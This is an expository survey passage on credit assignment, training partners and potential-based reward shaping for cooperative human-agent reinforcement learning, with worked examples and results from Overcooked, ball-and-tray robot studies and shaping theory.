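A program can sometimes find out what would have happened after a different decision by running the alternative. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) does this for teams of language models by restarting from the point where an agent made a decision. According to the paper, doing this in a physical environment requires resetting the world, which is difficult or impossible. A person would also remember the first attempt. A critic or a model of the human therefore has to predict the alternative outcome, and the division of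 credit is only as accurate as that prediction.

People also get better with practice. Suppose the agent tries one route during a person's first week, when the pair succeeds 50% of the time, and another during the second week, when practice alone would have raised success to 80%. The second route will look better even if it is no better than the first. Alternating the two routes within each week would give a fairer comparison.

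One result suggests that large teams can sometimes learn without dividing the credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained language-model teams of up to nine agents, giving every agent the same credit for the outcome. During training, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a test of mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as a team with up to eight specialists and 23.8% alone. A single agent allowed to produce as much text as a team recovered about four fifths of the average gain from teamwork, so much of the team's advantage came from extra computation.

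All the agents in that team shared one set of network weights and learned from large batches of episodes, so errors in the credit assigned to any one agent could average out. A human and an agent share no weights and have far fewer episodes together. The training of Kimi K2.5, which Zarov and colleagues describe for contrast, is closer to the human case. Its developers trained only the agent that coordinated the others and kept the rest fixed, partly because it was unclear which agents deserved credit.

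### Giving each partner a different reward

The team may do better if its members learn from rewards that differ from the team's. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, judge success by the team's reward but let each agent plan with its own guidance reward. The best guidance rewards are those that lead to the highest team return, given the agents' limitations. In their experiments, each agent's guidance reward was

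team reward + coefficient × bonus for visiting places it hasn't been recently

Each agent adjusted its own coefficient from experience. A positive coefficient encourages exploring, and a negative one encourages staying put.

In Food-Shelter, two agents had to gather food that kept appearing in new places and repair a shelter that broke with probability 0.3 on each step. They did best with separate guidance rewards, slightly worse with a single learned reward they shared, and far worse with the plain team reward. One agent usually learned a positive coefficient and looked for food, while the other learned a slightly negative one and stayed near the shelter. When Liu and colleagues added a "stay" action, the food gatherer wasted 185 of 5,000 steps on it in one setting, compared with 1,113 under the plain team reward.

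In Pursuit, two agents had to trap their prey in a corner, and the only reward was 1 for catching it. The agents had the same kind of job, and a single learned reward shared by both worked better than separate ones, though either option beat the plain team reward. Separate rewards therefore help most when the partners need different roles. They also help only agents that can't plan far enough ahead. In Food-Shelter, the agents that planned furthest ahead divided the work just as well with the plain team reward as with separate ones.

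With a human partner, the designer can set only the agent's guidance reward. If the person prefers to stay at the shelter, the agent needs a reward that sends it out for food. If the person would rather explore, it needs one that keeps it at the shelter. A coefficient learned with one person could therefore leave both the agent and a new partner guarding the shelter.

Fayad and Ibrahim give one agent an extra incentive to help its teammates progress. In Push-Box, where success earns a reward of 1,000, their team averaged 147, compared with 136 for the best alternative they tested. In Secret Room, two agents use switches to open doors and must both reach the same small room. Their team succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 46% for the best alternative. The method also rewards agents for trying new combinations of actions, so the results don't show how much the incentive to help contributed.

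### Ranking contributions

It may be easier to judge which partner contributed more than to put a number on each contribution. In *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model that can interpret images compares the camera views of two robots at a time and picks the one contributing more to the team. It sees each pair in both orders, which reduces any bias towards the robot shown first. The program then finds the scores c that best fit the answers, using the formula

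probability that i ranks above j = exp(cᵢ) ÷ (exp(cᵢ) + exp(cⱼ))

A score lead of 1, for instance, corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The program converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses the changes in these shares as a shaping reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that received only sparse rewards from the task. Two robots passed through a doorway without colliding in 52% of attempts, three herded sheep successfully in 68%, and four collected all the balls in a room in 46%. None of the alternatives they chose for comparison, including QMIX and COMA, reached 50% on any task. When the image model scored each robot directly, training was less stable and results were worse overall. After training in a simulated copy of a room, two real robots passed through the real room's doorway in 16 of 25 attempts.

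The two strongest image models agreed with a dense reward the designers wrote for testing in over 70% of comparisons. Most mistakes came when all the robots were facing a wall. Wang and colleagues show that the scores would match Shapley values if the image model's preferences already followed those values, but they don't claim that this happens in practice.

All the partners in these tests were robots. With one human and one agent, there is only one pair to compare, so the method has fewer judgements to average out mistakes. The person might also have to wear a camera, and the images could miss contributions such as planning or deliberately waiting. Since the shares add up to 1, the agent's share falls when the person does more, even if the agent works as well as before. The shaping method is meant to cancel these gains and losses over a whole episode, but they could still mislead the agent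 during learning.

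## How the training partner affects the learned policy

When partners can reach a goal in several equally good ways, a reward for reaching it together doesn't determine which way they should use. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor get past each other if both keep right or both keep left, and bump into each other otherwise. Both conventions earn the same reward, so an agent learns whichever one its training partner uses.

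The training partner also affects whether the agent learns to look before it moves. Suppose that passing without delay is worth 1, a collision costs three steps, and the agent can wait one step to see which side the other person takes. With γ = 0.9, passing is worth 0.73 after a collision and 0.9 after waiting. If every training partner keeps right, the agent does best by keeping right without waiting. If half of them keep left, keeping right without waiting earns about 0.86 on average, so waiting is better. Waiting stops being worthwhile once more than 63% of the training partners keep to the same side.

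Larger teams have more conventions to choose from. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a test task in which four agents start in the middle of a 5 × 5 grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. They can divide the goals among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, scored 990 with those copies but only 77 with agents trained separately in the same way.

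### Training with copies or with a model of people

Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, but it works less well when players share a reward, and Carroll and colleagues explain why. An agent that plans for a perfect opponent does better than expected when the opponent makes a mistake, but an agent that plans for a perfect partner does worse than expected when the partner makes one. In their example, the competitive agent gets 7 instead of the expected 3, while the cooperative agent gets 1 instead of the expected 8.

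The researchers trained agents for each of five kitchens in three ways: by self-play, in a small group of agents learning together, and with a human model that copied recorded moves. They then paired the agents with a second human model, built from separate recordings. Agents that had trained only with other agents did far worse with this second model than with each other, and often no better than a program that imitated people. Agents trained with the first human model did much better.

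The advantage was smaller with real people. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. These results exclude 41 games, many because the players mostly got in the agent's way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play agents narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

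The self-play agents often failed by sticking to one convention. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would go round the same way and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they waited for soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. Agents trained with the human model used both pots and tended to follow the person's route when carrying onions. People also adapted, for example by staying out of a corner that a self-play agent always used when carrying soup. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this made the gap between the two kinds of agent smaller with people than with the model that stood in for them, which could not adapt.

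An agent can also learn to leave the work to a competent training partner. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a good human model from the start never learned to play well and let the model earn the reward alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copies of itself with the human model. They skipped the self-play stage in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

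### Adding half-trained partners

The human model may have helped because it resembled people, or because it was less predictable than a self-play agent. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that training with varied partners can work well without recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents separately so that they can settle on different conventions. It saves a copy of each agent before training, when the agent reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then learns a best response to all 96 fixed copies.

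The copies from earlier in training made a large difference. These are the average numbers of soups delivered in games of 540 steps:

| Test partner | Trained with finished partners only | Trained with all saved partners |
|---|---|---|
| Human stand-in | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Varied self-play agents | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 8.6 |

Training with fully trained partners that had different kinds of network raised the score with the human stand-in only to 7.0. The partners' range of skill therefore seems to have mattered more than the variety of their networks. An agent that trains only with experts never has to work around a partner who stands still, and people stood still for much of the game.

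In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, and players preferred these agents to all the others, including agents trained with a model of human play. That model was based on only five recorded games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier study, so a better model might have narrowed the gap.

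Weak partners can also teach the agent not to help. In the switch-and-door example, suppose the training partner uses an open door with probability q and otherwise takes the long way. With γ = 0.9, an agent rewarded with the sum of both returns should open the door only if q is above 0.61. If its training partners vary and it can't tell them apart, the agent has to decide based on their average q. An agent that remembers whether its partner used the last door can learn to open the next one only when the partner is likely to use it. Strouse and colleagues gave their agents a memory of the current game, which allows this adjustment.

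### Partners who want something else

All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play learn from the same task reward, however skilled they are. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, give an example where this causes trouble. In their Distant Tomato kitchen, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner learned to make only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with these partners added onions and ruined it.

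Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner its own hidden reward:

hidden reward = w₁ × event 1 + w₂ × event 2 + …

The program creates each hidden reward by assigning random weights to events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. It trains a partner on each hidden reward and keeps the partners that behave differently from one another. These make up half of the final pool, and the other half learn from the task reward. The agent then trains with the whole pool, but its own reward is still the task reward.

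Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a best response under some hidden reward, because a reward for making exactly those moves would be enough. The result doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent, and in practice the designer still has to choose a useful list of events.

With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the new agent averaged 277.9 points, compared with 15.6 for Fictitious Co-Play and at most 23.3 for the other alternatives. With partner models trained on human recordings, it only matched the best alternative in two of three kitchens and was slightly ahead in the third.

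Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, also played with the agents. When they could play freely, they preferred the new agent. When asked to score as highly as possible, they did about equally well with every agent in two simple kitchens. In the more complicated Many Orders kitchen, they averaged 383 points with the new agent and 317 to 324 with the others. In Distant Tomato, the new agent was the only one that correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot, and it barely lowered the scores of people who preferred onions.

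The agent helps with tomato soup because tomato soup earns points too. If the person were making something that earned no task reward, the agent would have no reason to help, even if it recognised what they were doing. To help, it would need to infer the person's goal and include it in its own objective.

### Adapting to new partners

Methods from 2025 and 2026 do better than these earlier ones. Kang and colleagues create variety by penalising training partners for going near randomly chosen places, so they find other ways to do the task. The method gradually removes the penalty from places the task depends on, such as where the plates are. The agent trains on the original reward, half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself. In the four-goal task, it scored 957 with separately trained partners, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play. In a study with 40 people, it scored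 highest in all five Overcooked kitchens and had the fewest collisions with people per delivery.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the partners and the environment together. In one of their tests, two agents are rewarded only when both reach and stay on the same one of two goals, which is close to a terminal reward. Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals were in new places. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts could handle new goal locations, but when the partners were also new, they scored only about half as much as the paper's method.

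Zhang and colleagues also tested their agent with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens it had never seen. It outscored several agents that had trained in those kitchens. Part of its training was to predict the next state, which requires some idea of what the partner will do, and its network came to track how skilled the partner was. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, but with a beginner it tended to finish filling the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

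Other agents adapt from one game to the next. The system in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) receives a record of the last five games with its partner and predicts the best response to that partner. It learned to do this from recordings of 36 agents, each trained to work with a partner that had its own hidden preferences. The network's weights stay fixed during play, and only the record changes.

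With new simulated partners in five kitchens, CooT averaged 69 points per game, compared with 56 for Hidden-Utility Self-Play, though it was slightly behind in two of the kitchens. Most of its improvement came within 15 games. After a sudden change of partner, CooT recovered in one to six games, 3.67 on average. Continuing to train the hidden-utility agent during play hardly changed its score. CooT did worse when it was given more than five past games, probably because the older games were a poorer guide to how the partner was currently playing.

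Thirty-six people played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and between 40.5 and 53.0 with the others, and half of them chose CooT as the best partner. CooT adapts to a partner by learning from their finished games together, so it can't adapt this way to someone who does a task only once.

Two other studies found gains from adapting to real people. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports that an agent that models its partner's strategy scored higher than two alternatives in a study with 119 participants. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports joint rewards 22% to 47% higher than those of an earlier adaptive agent.

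The best recent results with unfamiliar programs come from language models that write the policy as computer code. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model up to two hours to write a policy, test it with copies of itself and revise it. They told the models to aim for high scores with partners that someone else had developed independently. The test was Overcooked V2, a harder set of kitchens, some of which require partners to agree on a convention during the game. These are average scores over six kitchens:

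| Method | With copies of itself | With separately made partners of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra writing code | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 writing code | 185 | 176 |

Fictitious Co-Play scored poorly even with its own copies, so it had trouble learning these kitchens at all. Policies written by different models worked well together. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise their score with copies of themselves instead, the stronger models wrote policies that depended more on private conventions.

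The models may agree more easily because they were trained on similar data, much as strangers have common ideas about what an action means. Chirra and colleagues tested the policies with programs, not people. In Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, one test partner was a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Fable's policies averaged 14.87 points with this bot, and 20.25 when the model was given a description of the conventions. The bot averages 21.05 with a copy of itself.

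### Learning beside a real person

All the agents above finished training before they worked with a person. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020), agents learned while playing with people. They played the ball-and-tray game in which the agent receives +10 at the goal and −1 on every other step.

A robot arm holds a tray 50 centimetres square, with a hole near one corner and a barrier with a 9-centimetre gap. The person tilts the tray along one axis by moving a smaller tray in their hands, and the agent tilts it along the other. Neither can get the ball into the hole alone. The agent receives the ball's position and velocity and the tray's angles and rotation speeds, but not the position of the hole. It chooses a new action every 200 milliseconds, an interval called a control frame. A trial ends when the ball reaches the hole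 or after 200 frames (40 seconds). The agent cannot end a trial early to avoid the remaining penalties.

In a pilot study, ten people each played 15 trials with an untrained agent, stopping early if they reached ten minutes. The agent learned from the stored frames after the eighth trial and again after the last. Each person then played ten test trials with their agent and ten with an expert, one of the system's designers, who took over the agent's axis. The two humans could not see each other or talk.

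Five of the ten players did about as well with the agent as with the expert, and the other five did worse. The players who did worse had reached the goal at most once in the first 500 control frames (100 seconds of play). Until the first success, every frame brings the same reward of −1, so the agent has no information about where the ball should go.

Shafti and colleagues suggest that these people may have been worse players. That could still fit with their doing better with the expert, because an expert can make up for a weak partner in ways a new agent can't. The study had only ten players and didn't control who succeeded early, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that early successes caused the difference.

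In the main study, seven new players all started with the same agent, which had already learned from eight trials with the expert. It could send the ball towards the goal but couldn't get it past the barrier. Each person played 80 trials, which took less than an hour. After every trial, the agent learned from the last five. The players then tried their own agent, three agents from the pilot study and one trained with the expert, without knowing which was which.

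Three players did consistently well with their own agents, two had middling results and two did badly. The three best did much worse with one of the pilot agents, while three of the weaker players did better with that agent than with their own. One of the two who did badly matched the best scores in the study with another pilot agent. These weaker players' poor results therefore came at least partly from the agents they had trained.

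Shafti and colleagues compared the agents by giving them all the same 1,265,625 combinations of ball and tray positions and movements and recording what each agent did. People generally did better with agents that behaved more like their own, although the weaker players' success with the pilot agent was an exception. The agents had become partly specific to the people they trained with. Two of the best players' agents had changed most near the goal, where the starting policy was poor, while the agents of the two players who did badly had changed most around the barrier, where the starting policy was already good.

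In a later experiment, *Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022), the person and the agent also control one axis each, moving a robot arm to the centre of a square. The experiment uses transfer learning, in which an agent starts with what it or another agent has already learned.

### How the person's skill changes what a reward can teach

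With a terminal reward, the person's skill affects how many successes the agent can learn from. Suppose a skilled person working with an untrained agent gets the ball into the hole in 30% of trials, and a beginner does so in 3%. Over 15 training trials, the chance of no success is 0.5% with the skilled person and 63% with the beginner. Both agents have the same reward function, but the beginner's agent will probably finish training without receiving the reward for success.

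Too much skill can also be a problem, as in the kitchens where the human model earned the reward alone. The agent learns from the difference between how often the pair succeeds when it helps and how often it succeeds when it doesn't. The last column of this table shows roughly how many trials it takes to detect that difference with the same confidence, relative to the middle case:

| Person | Success with help | Success without help | Relative number of trials |
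|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5% | 0% | 13 |
| Intermediate | 70% | 20% | 1 |
| Expert | 95% | 90% | 37 |

The agent trained with an expert learns slowest, but this matters less because the pair nearly always succeeds anyway. Discounting or a step penalty also lets this agent learn from how quickly they finish. Neither helps when a beginner and their agent never reach the goal, because every failed trial has the same return.

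Half-trained partners are less useful for training when the agent can't reach the goal alone. In most Overcooked kitchens, an agent can serve soup by itself, so it can earn rewards even beside a partner who acts at random. In the tray game, or at a door that needs two people, an agent with such a partner gets almost no rewards to learn from. The designer can start with competent partners and add weaker ones later, or make the task easier for a beginner, for example by starting the ball on the goal's side of the barrier in the tray game.

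The designer also has to check for early successes with each new person. Vasan and colleagues could tune the time limit for a robot working alone, but when the robot shares the task, a limit that is long enough with one person may be too short with another.

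## Shaping rewards that leave the best policies unchanged

A designer can add rewards for progress so that the agent has something to learn from before its first success. The agent may then learn to collect these rewards instead of finishing the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recalls a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it earned rewards while moving closer to the goal and lost nothing while moving away.

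Potential-based shaping takes back the reward for progress whenever the agent loses that progress, so the agent can't collect extra reward by repeatedly losing and regaining it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

### Why the added rewards cancel

The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds the shaping reward

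F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, γ = 0.9, and the agent starts three steps away.

| Step | Distance | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 2 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 0.81 |

The last column adds up to 3, the starting distance. If the agent waits for a step first, it gets 0.3 for waiting, and the 3 that follows is worth 2.7 because it comes a step later. The total is 3 again. If the agent first steps away from the goal, it gets −0.6 for that step and 3.6 after discounting for the four steps to the goal, which also adds up to 3.

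The same cancellation happens on any path. For a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Arriving at s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and leaving it subtracts γΦ(s₁). Every state between the first and the last cancels in this way, leaving

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 at the goal, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every path from that start gets the same addition, so every policy's average return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds even when actions have random outcomes.

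Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some task. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know enough about that task to check.

The shaping reward must use the same γ as the learner. If the shaping uses γ = 1, the agent in the example above gets 1 for each step closer. A learner with γ = 0.9 then values the direct path at 2.71 and the path with a wait at 2.44, so the shaping gives the agent an extra incentive to hurry. If the potentials were positive, the same mismatch would reward lingering. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020), which trained agents to move items around a simulated factory, used γ = 1 in the shaping and 0.95 for most of the learners, but Ritz and colleagues judged the practical effect negligible there.

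### What happens when the episode ends

Suppose a time limit ends the episode after the second step, with the agent one step short of the goal. The shaping rewards add up to 1.2 + 0.99 = 2.19 instead of 3, because the term γ²Φ(s₂) = 0.81 × (−1) is left over. The total therefore depends on where the episode stops, which the agent can influence.

This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the limit is ten steps and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The first policy reaches the goal on step 10 half the time and otherwise ends ten steps away. The second always ends one step away.

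| Policy | Original return | Leftover potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.19 | −1.74 | −1.55 |
| Timid | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The timid policy scores higher, although it never reaches the goal.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an episode can end in two places. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, shaping makes the last step worth 109 at the first and 900 at the second, so the agent learns to go to the wrong one.

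His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends because of a time limit. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. In the example of the agent one step short, the second shaping reward becomes 0.9 × 0 + 2 = 2, or 1.8 after discounting, and the total is 3 again. The agent gets more for running out of time than it would have got for an ordinary step forward, but this only brings its total up to the amount that every other path receives.

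Two simpler remedies don't work in general. Grześ earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but the leftover then comes from the second-to-last state. In the three-step example, dropping the final 1.0 brings the total back to 2.19. Giving every final state the same nonzero potential works only without discounting, because discounting makes the leftover depend on when the episode ends.

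### Several players

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee to several players. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved it for games in which players have different rewards and each has its own potential, set to zero in final states.

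The result follows from the single-player case. If the partner's policy is fixed, shaping changes a player's return by −Φ(s₀) whichever policy that player chooses. The player's best responses therefore stay the same, and so does the set of Nash equilibria. Lu and colleagues also show that an added reward of any other form can change the equilibria of some game.

Since the potentials can differ, the designer can shape the agent's reward alone.

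The rule about final states also matters here. Grześ describes a game in which two players' choices lead to a reward of 10, 9 or −10. Ending at −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first player could secure the 9 instead. But it becomes one if that ending has a large enough potential and the program doesn't reset it. Without discounting, any potential above 20 is enough, because −10 plus the potential then exceeds the best reward of 10.

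### What the guarantee leaves open

Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged also preserves the bad ones. In the switch-and-door example, when both walkers must arrive, the pair can settle on arriving by step 6 through the door or by step 9 without it. Shaping removes neither equilibrium, but it can affect which one the pair learns.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with estimates based on the potentials. If the potential is 0.5 whenever the door is open and 0 otherwise, the agent starts as if an open door were worth 0.5. It therefore opens the door often in early training, which gives the human a chance to discover the shorter route. A potential that favours the squares beyond the switch would make the pair more likely to settle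 on step 9.

The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed either. A misleading potential gives the agent misleading initial estimates, which it has to unlearn. Ritz and colleagues note that shaping can raise or lower a team's performance, depending on the task and the potential.

The theorem compares the agent's policies against a fixed partner policy, but a person can also change theirs in response to how the agent behaves during training. Suppose the agent's objective is the sum of both returns, and opening the door is worthwhile only if the human uses the open door more than 61% of the time. Shaping based on the agent's own distance to the goal makes it walk straight past the switch early in training. The human keeps finding the door shut and stops checking it. If their chance of using an open door falls from 80% to 30%, going straight becomes the agent's best response. The theorem still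 holds, but the pair does worse than it might have without shaping.

Potential-based shaping also cannot make an agent with a selfish objective helpful. Suppose only the agent's own arrival counts, and the designer adds a potential of 0.5 for an open door. The agent gets 0.45 for stepping on the switch, then −0.05 on each of the next three steps and −0.5 on arrival. After discounting, these add up to exactly 0. The agent may press the switch while learning, but once it has learned the task, it will go straight to its goal. A designer who wants the agent to open the door has to change the objective.

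### Choosing a potential for a joint goal

All potentials leave the best policies unchanged, so the designer can choose the one that guides early learning best. In the switch-and-door example, the agent chooses on step 2 between the switch and the square ahead. It is then three steps from its goal, and the human is eight steps from theirs by the long way. If the agent takes the switch, it is four steps away afterwards and the human is three. If it goes straight, it is two steps away and the human is seven. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards for that step are:

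| Potential | Onto the switch | Straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the agent's own distance | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Minus both distances added together | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Minus the farther partner's distance | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 once the door is open | 0.45 | 0 |

The agent's own distance is the easiest to measure, but it steers the agent away from the switch. The farther partner's distance matches a reward for joint arrival more closely, since the reward comes when the slower walker arrives. But it gives the agent little help in finding its own goal, because the agent's ordinary steps don't affect the potential while the human is farther away. Adding the two distances avoids this problem.

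Distances to the human's goal are useful only if the program measures them along routes the human can walk. Straight-line distance doesn't change when the door opens, so it gives the agent no credit for the switch. The program also has to guess where the human is going. A wrong guess in the potential can slow learning but doesn't change the best policy, whereas a wrong guess in the objective does.

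A potential based on completed subtasks doesn't require distances, but the designer has to know which subtasks matter. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko take these subtasks from planning knowledge, a formal description of what each action requires and changes. For the two walkers, a plan might be to press the switch, walk through the door and go to both goals, with the potential rising as they complete each part.

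In theory, an excellent potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state, and Ng and colleagues suggested using it where it is known. The best action then brings a total reward of zero on average, and every worse action brings less, so the learner can judge an action by its immediate reward. But a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train the agent. The returns also depend on the partner, so a potential that works well with one person may work poorly with another.

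*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested potentials based on completed subtasks. Each agent gets a task, such as reaching token 6 and then token 8, in rooms whose doors open only while an agent stands on the right button. The team gets a reward of 1 when every agent has finished. Each agent's potential is 0 until it finishes its own task and 1 afterwards.

Without shaping, every version of the method learned only poor solutions. With shaping, teams of two in one layout completed 82% or 86% of tasks like those in training, depending on how the network represented the tasks. In a four-agent layout, the corresponding figures were 74% and 57%. The agents still learned to help each other, for example by holding doors open.

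The potential in the paper's formula stays at 1 when the episode ends, but Grześ's rule requires it to be 0. If the program follows the formula exactly, an agent that finishes its own task keeps a reward for doing so even if the team fails. Suppose that under one plan, the agent always finishes its own task but the team has only a 50% chance of success. Under another, the team has a 70% chance, and the agent finishes its task only when the team succeeds. Ignoring discounting, the agent gets 1.5 on average from the first plan and 1.4 from the second, so it would choose the plan that is worse for the team.

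### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to change the potential as the program learns more about the task or the partner. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, show that this is safe if the potential depends on the time as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent is in state s, and t′ is the time when it reaches s′. When the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the same potential it added when the agent arrived.

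Suppose all the potentials double just as the agent in the three-step example completes its first step. The potentials along the path are then −3, −4, −2 and 0, and the shaping rewards are −0.6, 2.2 and 2.0. Their discounted sum is still 3. If the program instead uses the old potentials for the whole first step and the new ones afterwards, the rewards are 1.2, 2.2 and 2.0. Their discounted sum rises to 4.8 because the second state's potential is −2 when the agent arrives and −4 when it leaves, so the two terms no longer cancel.

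Learning from stored steps can cause the same error. Many learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample at random. Suppose two routes to the goal are equally long, but the agent last tried the first step of one route before the potentials doubled. The learner combines that old step with newer ones and values the shaping rewards on that route at 4.8, while it values those on the other route, where all the steps are recent, at 6.0. The difference of 1.2 is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. The learner can avoid this error by storing the states and recalculating the shaping rewards whenever it draws a step.

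*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training. It lists replay buffers, bootstrapped critics and reward normalisation among the features of modern learners that determine whether the guarantees still hold.

A bootstrapped critic learns the value of a state partly from its own estimate for the next state. If a state's potential rises by 2, the correct estimate for that state under the shaped reward falls by 2, and the critic's estimate is wrong until it learns the new value. If the potential keeps changing faster than the critic can learn, the estimates never converge. According to Bahrpeyma, how the speed of adaptation affects the learner's stability is unresolved.

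Normalisation can change the best policy even when the potential is fixed, as Albrecht and colleagues' example of rescaled rewards shows. Subtracting the average reward is equivalent to using the same constant potential for every state without resetting it to zero at the end.

Some researchers have tried potentials that depend on more than the state and the time. Forbes and colleagues let them depend on everything that has happened in training so far, which covers many bonuses for exploring new places. Their guarantee holds only if the bonus does not depend on what happens later, so it does not cover the credit-based potential in Kapoor and colleagues' TAR². Forbes and colleagues also describe a 2015 method whose potential depended on the agent's actions. Other researchers proved in 2022 that this method preserved the best choice only for the first action of an episode.

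### Combining potentials with difference rewards

Potential-based shaping helps assign credit over time, and difference rewards help assign it between partners. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, combines them in two ways.

One method keeps the team's reward and sets the agent's potential to the result the team would have had without that agent. A difference reward instead subtracts this result from the team's reward. Using the result as a potential keeps the equilibria of the original game, and the designer doesn't have to invent a potential for each task.

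The other method starts with the difference reward and adds a potential that the designer has chosen:

agent's reward = difference reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the best cases, agents using this second method learned 23.8 times faster than agents using difference rewards alone, or reached joint policies that were 196% better.

Adding a potential doesn't correct a badly calculated difference reward. In the earlier locked-door example, the potential would change every policy's return by the same amount, so the agent would still do best by leading the person to the door.

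### Letting programs design the shaping

*ARMS*, a method from Abboud and Gal (2026), learns a shaping reward from the agents' experience. It compares pairs of short recordings of that experience and trains a network to give a higher total reward to the recording that earned more of the original reward. The agents then learn only from the network's rewards, so ARMS replaces the original reward instead of adding a potential to it.

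Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if the new reward ranks all possible recordings in exactly the same order as the original. A trained network will only approximate that order. The proof also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain, because keeping the order isn't enough when chance is involved. For example, an even chance of 0 or 1 averages 0.5, which is better than a certain 0.4. If the new reward changes the 0.4 to 0.8 and leaves 0 and 1 alone, the order is the same but the certain option becomes better. A person who doesn't always act the same way makes outcomes uncertain for the agent, so the proof wouldn't cover most human partners.

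The test was a 20 × 20 map, with obstacles on 30% of it, where each agent gets a new goal whenever it reaches the last one. Agents earned a small reward for each waypoint on their route, but the program held these rewards back and paid them out at fixed intervals. The comparison used a potential based on the number of rows and columns to the goal, ignoring obstacles. These are the total waypoint rewards for 16 agents trained with IPPO:

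| Steps between payments | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
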